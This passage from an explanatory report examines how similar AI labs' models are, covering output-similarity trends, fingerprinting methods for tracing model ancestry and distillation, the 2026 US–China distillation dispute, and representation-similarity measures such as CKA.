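For the creativity test, β was −0.01385, so the fitted distance fell by 8 × 0.01385 = 0.11 between the first and last periods, from about 0.50. For the 100 queries, β was −0.00167, and the fitted distance fell by only 0.013, from about 0.34. To stop providers with many models from dominating the result, the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and both slopes were negative every time.

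The embedding distance between models also fell in Qiu and colleagues' data, by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026. The increases came from other measures, including 9.6% for sentence-by-sentence matching and 169% for stock closing phrases. For example, two newer models might both answer a question about sleeping badly with general advice on routines, which moves their embeddings closer, even though their specific tips have less in common than before.

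Models repeating themselves more could also explain part of the fall in embedding distance. Under the formula near the start of this section, the distance between models shrinks when each model's answers vary less, even if the gap between their average answers stays the same. Patel and colleagues collected only one answer per prompt from each model, so they couldn't check for this.

Other factors could also explain their result. More providers released models in the later periods, and some newcomers may have trained on the outputs of established models. In the creativity test, the researchers embedded each model's whole list of uses at once. If newer models write longer lists, their embeddings could be more similar simply because each embedding averages over more ideas.

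Qiu and colleagues' trend is based on a narrower sample. Five families provide only ten pairs each year, and a single unusual release affects four of them. The significance tests account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of families, so they don't show that other labs' models followed the same trend. Only one of the five families, Google's Gemma, comes from one of the three leading American labs. The 25 measures also overlap (two are about lists, for example), so the 14 increases are not 14 separate pieces of evidence.

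The rise in sentence-matching distance is the most interesting of the increases because that measure came closest to people's judgements of meaning. But differences in length also grew, by 31.5%, and could explain part of the apparent divergence in content, since a long answer will contain sentences with no match in a short one.

Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that models' answers have become more similar in general theme. They don't establish that frontier labs' models increasingly offer the same specific ideas, and neither study shows whether the labs' methods have converged.

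### A procedure for comparing labs

1. **Prompts.** Choose at least 100 prompts of several kinds before looking at any answers. Remove instructions about format, and write several versions of each prompt. Give every model the same system instructions.
2. **Samples.** Collect 30 to 50 answers per prompt from each model, and discard incoherent ones, which can look like diversity. Report within-model and between-model distances separately, and keep pairs from the same lab apart from pairs from different labs.
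3. **Baseline.** Use human answers to the same prompts, with checks that people really wrote them and a similar length limit for people and models. If that isn't possible, use pairs of answers that have different ideas. Unrelated prompts are too weak a baseline.
4. **Several measures.** Combine embedding distance with sentence-by-sentence matching and a count of distinct ideas. Measure layout and style separately. For trends, check whether the result depends on any one lab by leaving each out in turn.
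5. **Human check.** Ask people to rate a sample of pairs for meaning and form without knowing which models wrote them. Use their ratings to decide which measures to trust and what score counts as similar.

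## Detecting shared ancestry and copying between models

If lab B's model closely resembles lab A's, B may have arrived at the same method independently, further trained A's published weights, or trained its own model on answers from A's model. Researchers who can't tell these cases apart could mistake copying for independent convergence. If ten models all descend from one, a survey of them mostly samples one lab's decisions.

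Researchers use fingerprints, patterns that identify a model or its relatives, to look for shared ancestry. Behavioural fingerprints come from a model's outputs, and others come from its weights or internal states.

### Family trees from sampled text

Biologists infer how populations are related from how often they carry the same gene variants. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, did the same with language models. They treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and the text the model produces next as the variant it carries. The method has four steps:

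1. Take 128 lines of mathematics or code and cut each one off partway, so that several continuations are plausible.
2. Have every model continue each line 32 times, and record the first four characters. Models divide words into tokens differently, so comparing characters is fairer than comparing tokens.
3. Calculate the similarity of each pair of models.
4. Convert similarities to distances and draw a tree with neighbour joining, a standard algorithm from genetics that builds the tree by joining two branches at a time.

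The similarity formula is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²)

where P₁(a|g) is the share of model 1's continuations of prompt g that begin with a, and the sums cover all prompts and continuations. This is cosine similarity again. If one model continues a single prompt with "the" 75% of the time and "a" 25% of the time, and another does the reverse, S is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6. The distance is −ln S, or 0.51.

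On five models derived from Mistral 7B, the mathematics prompts recovered the documented family tree exactly, while the code prompts recovered its shape but misplaced the root. Yax and colleagues then compared 111 open and 45 closed models. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters, but OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were mixed together. These mixed models came from three organisations, each of which had trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two models can therefore be neighbours in the tree because they share data, even if neither descends from the other. Neighbour joining also produces a tree from any set of distances, even for models with no common ancestor.

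The method needs only text and about 4,096 short queries per model, but each model has to continue the exact text it receives. Chat services add hidden markers to the user's text, which changes the prompt. Only 14 of the 45 closed models avoided this problem.

### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) used prompts that suit chat services. Models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own biases. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53. The full test has ten such tasks, including naming a colour and flipping a coin, in four languages. Bruckner gave each task to most models 30 times.

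To compare two models' answers, Bruckner used the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

P and Q are the two models' answer shares, and H is Shannon entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the models have no answers in common. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Bekkerman and colleagues used to compare the vocabulary of papers. Suppose one model always answers 42, and another answers 42 half the time and 37 the other half. Their average shares are 75% for 42 and 25% for 37, which gives an entropy of 0.81. The models' separate entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

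The divergence between two halves of one model's answers, averaged over all 40 combinations of task and language, had a median of 0.140, compared with 0.463 between different models. Bruckner then assigned each of 163 models to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was correct 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

The same distances did badly at sorting the whole collection into families. Bruckner built a tree, cut it into 19 groups, and compared these with the 19 family labels using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. The score was 0.023, partly because one label, "other", covers 17 models from unrelated companies. A model's nearest neighbour can still be a relative when the rest of the family is scattered across the tree. Among the leading American labs, the nearest neighbour gave the right family for 19 of 21 GPT models,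 but for only 7 of 12 Claude models and 6 of 11 Gemini models.

The fingerprint is more useful for spotting particular cases. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but the model's answers had a divergence of only 0.141 from those of an open-weight Qwen model, about the same as the divergence between two halves of one model's answers. Kim and colleagues had already found that an earlier Palmyra model made almost exactly the same mistakes as one of Google's. Bruckner presents the Palmyra X5 result as a statistical finding and does not accuse anyone of fraud.

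How a company runs a model can also change the model's fingerprint. When two companies served the same model, the median divergence was 0.227, and ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *DISTDNA* that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint slightly more than switching to another model in the same family did. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o-series, so Bruckner's study leaves out some of the systems that matter most in a comparison of frontier labs.

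### Refusal directions

Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside it. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, published in February 2026, used these to find the direction in which a model's hidden states move when it meets a request it should refuse. They ran about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through each model and calculated, at each layer,

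r = (average harmful state − average harmless state) / length of that difference

They averaged r over the middle 90% of layers, scaled the result to length 1, and compared models by cosine similarity.

The method picked the correct base family, out of six, for all 76 derivatives. These included compressed copies, fine-tuned versions and merges of several models, but none made by pruning (deleting weights) or distillation, which both weaken the fingerprint. A pruned version of Llama 3.1 scored only 0.29 to 0.34 against five other models derived from Llama 3.1.

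A distilled version scored 0.53 to 0.63 against the four unpruned models. DeepSeek made it by training Llama on answers from its own R1 model, so the fingerprint still linked it to Llama, the source of its weights. If a lab trained a model from scratch on another model's answers, the new model would inherit no weights, and this method would probably miss the connection.

Among eight independently trained models, no pair scored above 0.031 or below -0.031. The scores averaged about 0.012 in absolute value, which is also what random directions would give in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common width for models of this size.

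### Spectral fingerprints

Another approach uses the weights alone, without any prompts. A model stores its weights in matrices, and a matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, combined the singular values σᵢ of each matrix into one number:

t = √(Σ σᵢ²)

The Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, which measures the matrix's overall size. Calculating it for every layer gives a profile of how the size of the weights changes through the network. Chen and colleagues stretched the profiles to equal length when models had different numbers of layers, correlated them, and averaged the correlations over seven types of matrix.

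Independently trained models scored lowest, models of different sizes from one series scored higher, and models built on the same base scored close to 1. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 have the same developer but differ in architecture and training data. They averaged 0.479, between the typical scores for independent models and for models in one series.

Models with the same base all score almost 1, so Chen and colleagues added a finer measure based on the directions that each matrix stretches most. The new score fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as they increased the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 from 10% of a dataset to all of it.

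| Fingerprint | Access needed | Use on closed models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | Text, with exact control of the prompt | Few | Shared data can look like shared ancestry |
| One-word answers | Text from any chat service | Most that can answer without reasoning first | Finds close relatives but sorts whole families poorly |
| Refusal direction | Weights and hidden states | None | Weak after pruning, and probably blind to distillation without shared weights |
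| Spectral profile | Weights only | None | Gives a scale of relatedness without a sharp cut-off |

### Why a fingerprint is a poor measure of method

Fingerprint designers look for traits that vary between models and stay stable within each one. Yax and colleagues avoided prompts such as "May the force be with", because every model would answer "you". Avoiding such prompts makes sense for drawing a family tree, but it excludes the kind of agreement that matters in a study of monoculture.

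A low similarity score doesn't mean that two models were built with different methods. Each training run normally starts from its own random weights, so a position in one model's hidden state has no counterpart in another's, and two labs could follow the same recipe and still get a score near zero. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 are both transformers from Meta, yet their refusal directions have a similarity of 0.007.

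A high score doesn't mean that the methods are alike either. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared two models' 20 most likely next tokens after each of 250 prompts. Its score is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two, minus the overlap the same models showed when the prompts didn't match. Pairs of Pythia models of different sizes, all transformers trained on a public dataset, the Pile, averaged 0.43. Pairs of Pythia and RWKV, a recurrent network also trained on the Pile, averaged the same. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.15. The score evidently depends on the training data and is barely affected by a fundamental difference in architecture.

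Models can also behave alike in most respects and still be easy to tell apart. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick a word, and 27 of them said "serendipity" at least once in four tries. When asked for a tree, the models said oak 94% of the time. Yet in a related test of how models respond to pressure from users, the labs' models had recognisable styles. Anthropic's models were more likely to name the user's feelings, and Google's more often cited their own nature or rules.

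Spectral fingerprints are a partial exception, because models in one series share a training recipe as well as a developer. Chen and colleagues also tuned one Qwen model with three post-training algorithms on the same data, and each algorithm altered different parts of the network. But such detailed comparisons require a common base model and full access to the weights, which outsiders don't have for the closed models they most want to compare.

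### Testing for distillation

Even strong similarity between two models' outputs doesn't show which model came first, because A's outputs are exactly as similar to B's as B's are to A's. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) inferred the direction from the probabilities that models assign to known training examples. Suppose a developer tunes A on mathematics, then makes B by tuning A on law. B keeps much of A's improvement on the mathematics examples and also improves on the law examples. B therefore scores much higher than A only on the law examples, which suggests that A is the parent.

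The method found the correct parent for 74% of models, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time in the seven-model trees. However, Ogawa and colleagues built the trees themselves, knew the full list of tuning tasks, and needed probabilities that many closed models don't provide. Their method also covers only models that inherit weights.

Distillation from a closed model is harder to detect. Wu and colleagues first tried to trace five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama weights on R1's answers. The fingerprint ranked the documented base model first for only one of the five, but in the top two for all of them. They then treated DeepSeek-V3 as the teacher and compared its first words with those of 13 models. The distilled students agreed with it 77% to 85% of the time, but Qwen3 models reached 86% and InternLM, from another Chinese lab, reached 85%. As a group,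 the students did not agree with DeepSeek-V3 significantly more often than other models by Chinese labs did (p = 0.13).

A before-and-after comparison was more informative. Llama 3.1 agreed with DeepSeek-V3 69% of the time, and the version that DeepSeek had distilled agreed 79%. This is only one pair, and other kinds of tuning might also have increased agreement. Outsiders could rarely repeat the test on a commercial model, because they would need a copy from before the suspected distillation.

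Labs have better options for protecting their own models. They can check their logs for suspicious accounts, or plant a statistical watermark in their models' answers and look for it in a competitor's model.

### The dispute over Chinese developers

Distillation became an international dispute in 2026. In February, according to the legal forum Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Google described similar attempts against Gemini.

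On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory listed the models each company had targeted. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. They said it had involved billions of tokens since at least late 2024, Caixin Global (2026) reported.

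China rejected the advisory the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). Its Ministry of Commerce had earlier responded to accusations about Kimi K3 in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes borrowing in both directions, with prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models. Those products do share ancestry with Chinese models, but building on weights released for others to use is different from evading access restrictions.

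Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which showed increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. According to Reuters, wider use of distillation could make US limits on sales of advanced chips to China less effective, because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of American models. This evidence makes a blanket denial of distillation hard to believe, although it doesn't show how much distillation contributed to any one model.

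The amount of text can't settle the question. Even 10 billion tokens would be only 0.03% of the 32 trillion that DeepSeek reports for V4, but distillation can work with as few as 1,000 examples. Public fingerprints can't settle it either, because they did poorly at separating known student models from others.

### Counting independent lineages

Anyone measuring how many approaches exist should count lineages instead of brand names. Wu and colleagues divided models from nine developer families into 11 lineage groups. They kept DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models separate from Qwen's own releases because DeepSeek had done the later training.

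Documented descendants are fairly easy to handle, but suspected ones need a range of estimates. Suppose five models, A to E, have equal shares of users. B's developer says it built B on A's weights. C's developer denies training on A's answers, but there is some evidence that it did. D and E have no known relatives. Counting names gives five, but the table puts A and B in one lineage and uses the Herfindahl version of the effective number.

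| Treatment of C | Sum of squared shares | Effective number of lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.28 | 3.57 |
| 50% chance of descent from A | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| Descendant of A | 0.44 | 2.27 |

The middle row averages the sums of squares from the other two. It also gives the effective number if C is definitely a partial copy, with a similarity of 0.5 to A's lineage. An analyst should publish the whole range, from 2.27 to 3.57, and explain why they chose any figure in between. A fingerprint score shouldn't serve as the similarity, because it can be near zero for labs with the same recipe and high for labs that only share data.

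A model's ancestry can also differ between stages of development. NVIDIA built one of its Nemotron models on Llama 3.3, but post-training changed it so much that Bruckner's test placed it closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model. The model should count as a Llama descendant in a study of architecture or pretraining, and as NVIDIA's own work in a study of post-training. Similarly, Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers and still have designed the model's attention layers itself. If several labs distil from the same American models, a study of post-training should also record that as a shared method.

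Whether to include descendants also depends on the purpose of the count. An insurer should include them all, because a flaw inherited from A would affect B's customers too. Someone asking whether labs have converged independently should calculate the average similarity with all pairs, then again without pairs that have a known or suspected link. If the average drops sharply, copying may explain much of the resemblance. If it barely changes, those links can't be the main cause, though undetected copying and shared training data still could be.

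## Inferring training methods from behaviour and internal representations

Two models with no common ancestor can still give similar answers. Tests on models with public training recipes show that such similarity is often unreliable evidence of similar training methods.

### Why similar outputs don't identify a method

Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes, so an analyst can infer mechanisms from mistakes. But models with different mechanisms might also make the same mistakes. A lab could use human ratings, AI ratings or worked examples to teach a model to decline dangerous requests, and the refusals might look much the same whichever it used. Two labs could also use the same algorithm with raters of different tastes, and end up with one terse model and one chatty one.

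How much a high similarity score reveals depends on how often it would occur anyway. Let p be the probability, before seeing any outputs, that two labs use the same method. Let s be the chance of a high score if they do, and d the chance of a high score if they don't. Then

P(same method, given a high score) = sp / (sp + d(1 − p))

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model was trained with a particular method, and that 90% of models trained with that method score high on a test. If 10% of models trained without the method also score high, a high score raises the probability that the method was used to 90%. If 80% of them do, it raises the probability only to 53%. An analyst can't work out either rate from the model's score alone and has to estimate both from models whose training methods are known.

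### Where in training the sameness appears

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples. Some developers follow this with direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on ranked answers, and then with reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The Allen Institute for AI has released models from each of these stages for its OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families. It pretrained OLMo 3 from scratch and built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1.

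In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) used these models to find out when answers become repetitive. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of the 100 queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. After supervised fine-tuning, one model's answers to the same query already had an average similarity above 0.7 for most queries, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The queries with the most repetitive answers also stayed largely the same, with rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994 from one stage to the next.

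To see whether fine-tuning causes the repetition or only reveals it, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they later tested. In further runs, they added one metaphor for each of those topics. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison for the topic, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison appeared in 1% to 12%. The model didn't pick up comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, at all.

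Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. That claim is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor from just five to seven copies. Their fine-tuning dataset was also far smaller than those used to train commercial chatbots. Still, the experiment is good evidence that some preferences exist before post-training starts.

They also tested base models directly. Base models continue text instead of following instructions, so the researchers began each prompt with "Sure! Happy to help." and let the model finish a metaphor. The table shows each model's most common comparison and its share of 100 answers.

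| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River (87%) | Thief (85%) | Thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | Time machine (30%) | Blanket (31%) | Ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | Shadow (51%) | Shadow (30%) | Shadow (37%) |
| Language | Bridge (21%) | Bridge (56%) | Bridge (43%) |
| Hope | Light (33%) | Candle (29%) | Lighthouse (34%) |

All three developers' base models agree on what to compare doubt and language to, so if two labs' chatbots both compare doubt to a shadow, that is little evidence that the labs use the same post-training. The preference could come from ordinary human writing, or from chatbot conversations in the pretraining data, which the cheerful opening may have prompted the models to imitate. Fortier and colleagues did not analyse that data, so they can't say which.

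Qiu and colleagues measured how similar OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are at each stage of training. The embedding distance between them was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after preference optimisation and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. Preference optimisation removed about a third of the distance, so pretraining and fine-tuning don't fully determine how similar the models end up. Some of the fall may only reflect each model becoming more repetitive.

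The two models became less alike in other ways. Their use of headers and stock opening and closing phrases diverged markedly during fine-tuning and had diverged further by the end of reinforcement learning, although they became more similar in how densely they used lists. Both models had gone through the same three kinds of training at the same organisation. An analyst who saw only the finished models might infer similar methods from the embeddings but different methods from the headers.

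Two pipelines from one organisation may not be typical. Qiu and colleagues cite work by Karouzos and colleagues, who found that the training stage at which diversity collapsed depended on the training data and the pipeline. A drop in the variety of a closed model's answers is therefore not enough to identify the stage that caused it.

### Changing the architecture

In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues tried a more drastic comparison. They took Falcon3 models with two architectures, transformer and Mamba, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and compared both with transformers from Meta and Mistral that had similar accuracy. The table gives CAPA scores, which measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce.

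| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Among the base models, the two Falcon models were the most similar pair, although their architectures differ. Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, and that switching to designs such as Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

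The same figures also give some support to the opposite view. In all four comparisons, the Falcon transformer was more than twice as similar to the outside transformers as Falcon Mamba was. Among the tuned models, the Falcon transformer was more similar to Llama and Mistral than to Falcon Mamba. Architecture may therefore matter quite a lot, though the Falcon models could also differ in training data, and one Mamba model is a very small sample.

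Scores were higher for tuned models in every row, and about four times as high for the Falcon transformer and Llama. Similar tuning data could explain this. But CAPA also depends on confidence, so tuning could have raised the scores partly by making the models more confident.

### Comparing models from the inside

For open-weight models, an analyst can also compare internal representations, which are lists of numbers such as hidden states. Since positions in two models' lists don't correspond, researchers check whether the models represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, a 2026 Quanta Magazine article, gives an example in which one model might place "dog" closer to "cat" and another might place it closer to "wolf".

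The most common measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Put one model's representations in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each number, and the other model's in a table Y. Subtract each column's average, so that every column adds up to zero. Then

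CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is equivalent to listing how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then taking the cosine similarity of the two lists.

Suppose each model represents an animal with a single number:

| | Dog | Wolf | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Model 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Model 3 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Model 1 groups dogs with wolves, and model 2 groups dogs with cats. For these two models, YᵀX is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, while XᵀX and YᵀY are both 6, so CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. Models 1 and 3 have a CKA of 1 because model 3's numbers are model 1's multiplied by −2.

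CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, but not every change that leaves a model's output the same. If a layer's values are X and the next layer multiplies them by weights W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W gives the same result for any invertible matrix A. Two networks can therefore behave identically and still have a CKA below 1. Kornblith and colleagues accept this because a measure that ignored all such changes would be useless for wide layers, as it would give the same score to any two representations with at least as many independent columns as there are inputs.

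"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, on networks whose training was known. CKA correctly matched the layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, where earlier measures had failed. Networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but different later ones, so the same architecture can produce different representations when the data change.

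A second measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, the analyst finds the k inputs closest to it in each model, counts how many are on both lists, and divides by k. If the two nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf" and "cat" in one model and "wolf" and "fox" in the other, the overlap is 1/2. The final score is the average over all inputs. With n inputs, unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), which is about 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

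### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues at MIT, 2024) uses nearest-neighbour overlap to argue that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the paper's analogy, text and images are the shadows, and models gradually learn about the world that casts them.

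Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wider range of tasks had more similar representations. In another test, vision models received pictures from Wikipedia and language models received the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the vision models represented as similar. This is stronger evidence of convergence than similarity among models trained on the same data, which could have learned the same quirks of that data.

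Huh and colleagues suggest that models' representations converge partly because few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. They also suggest that larger models, whatever their design, are more likely to reach the best solution because they can represent more possible solutions.

The captions and pictures may have made convergence look stronger than it is. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised three of the paper's four authors, pointed out to Quanta Magazine that each caption and its picture contain very similar information by design. Most images contain things that a caption can't convey. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that different kinds of data may capture different information about the world.

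### How size inflates similarity

A more technical problem is that unrelated representations have a CKA above zero. In the animal example, randomly reassigning model 2's numbers to the three animals gives a CKA of 1 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. The average is 0.5, so the original score of 0.25 was below chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that this effect grows with the width of the representations relative to the number of inputs. Large models are usually wider, so they can look more alike for that reason alone. They also have more layers. Researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and two models with 32 layers each offer 1,024 chances to find a good one. The correction has four steps:

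1. Calculate the similarity score as usual.
2. Shuffle one model's inputs so that they no longer match the other's, and recalculate. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. If the reported score is the best match between layers, each shuffled run must also use its best match and apply the same shuffle to every layer.

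Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable models therefore increasingly agree on which inputs are close together. There is much less evidence that they agree on the overall arrangement, although the remaining CKA correlation is consistent with some convergence.

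### Similar representations, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether similar representations lead to similar reasoning. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 open-weight language models from eight families. Most of their results come from the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this as models processing a problem in similar ways and then computing answers differently. Layer width can't explain the gap, since a model's early and late layers are normally equally wide. But late layers also prepare output in each model's own set of tokens, which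 could account for some of the gap.

Models were also more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct procedures, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They proposed this after seeing the result, and it needs a separate test.

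Two other results matter more for inferring methods. Pairs of models had a higher CKA when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906), so similar representations are not a reliable sign of similar behaviour. Untrained models with random weights also had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern (0.592 compared with 0.435), so the inflation that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA is unlikely to fully explain the difference.

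Untrained models have not learned from any data, so any similarity between their internal representations must come from the inputs and the transformer design. High similarity between two models' representations might therefore show only that both are transformers, which anyone with access to the weights would already know.

### If models converge because they learn the same world

Researchers still disagree about what models are converging on. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared 58 models and found that they converged towards language models in particular, rather than towards a neutral picture of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but argues that models can't converge to the world, because the world is not itself a representation. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures such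 as CKA can't establish what a representation is about. Two models could have matching patterns for reasons other than having learned the same facts.

If Huh and colleagues are even partly right, though, similarity is weak evidence of a shared method. Their vision and language models used different kinds of data and different training tasks, but still became more alike as they improved. Labs with different methods would often get high scores too, so d would be close to s in the formula near the start of this section, and a high score would barely change the probability that two labs use the same method. A large difference between two equally capable models would be more informative, although it could come from their data instead of their methods.

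Shared data would weaken the inference in much the same way. Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues that identified overlapping datasets and tasks as a cause of similar representations.

The argument about a common world applies less well to mistakes. If two models both give Canberra as the capital of Australia, they may simply have learned a fact. If both give Sydney, their agreement can't come from the facts, but it could come from a misconception repeated across the internet. Shared wrong answers are therefore better evidence than shared right ones that the models' training had something in common, though they don't show whether that was the data or the method.

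### Calibrating a measure on known recipes

Before using a similarity measure on closed models, an analyst can test it on models with published recipes.

1. Decide which choice the measure should detect, such as the architecture, the pretraining data or the post-training algorithm. A measure that works for one may fail for another.
2. Collect pairs of models that share this choice and pairs that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. If no suitable models exist, train small ones. Include models trained twice with the same recipe from different random starting weights, to see how much scores vary by chance.
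3. Test these pairs under the conditions that will apply to the closed models, with the same prompts, sampling settings and type of access. CKA needs internal representations, so an analyst can't use it on a model that provides only text.
4. Choose a threshold for a high score using some model families, then estimate s and d on other families. A threshold chosen and tested on the same models will look better than it is.
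5. Put s and d into the formula, and report the range of answers that the uncertainty allows.

Some measures fail at an early stage. For example, Wu and colleagues' token-overlap score is a promising measure of shared data, but it barely responds to architecture, so it would be useless for finding out whether a closed model is a transformer.

Small samples are a serious limitation. Suppose a measure gives high scores to 90% of pairs with the same method and to none of ten pairs with different methods. The best estimate of d is 0, which would make a high score conclusive. But if the true value of d were 26%, ten pairs would still have a 5% chance of producing no high scores. With that value of d and p at 50%, a high score would raise the probability of a shared method only to 78%. The uncertainty is greater if the same models appear in several pairs.

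Choosing p also requires judgement. If an analyst thinks there is only a 20% chance that two labs use the same method, the same figures give 46% instead of 78%. Publishing s and d separately lets readers substitute their own starting probability.

A measure that passes these tests may still fail on frontier models. The models with the most complete public recipes are usually smaller and less capable, and similarity can change with capability. Closed models also have hidden instructions and filters that affect their answers. An analyst can add comparable instructions and filters to the open models and check whether s and d change. If d rises with capability among the open models, the analyst should assume it is even higher for frontier models and treat a high score between two of them as weaker evidence.

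## Accounting for what labs keep secret

Frontier labs disclose very little about how they train closed models, and other sources are less reliable. A comparison of their methods therefore has to include a figure for how much the missing information could change the result.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 what happens after release. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the size of its training data.

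Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers compiled reports from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then challenge their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

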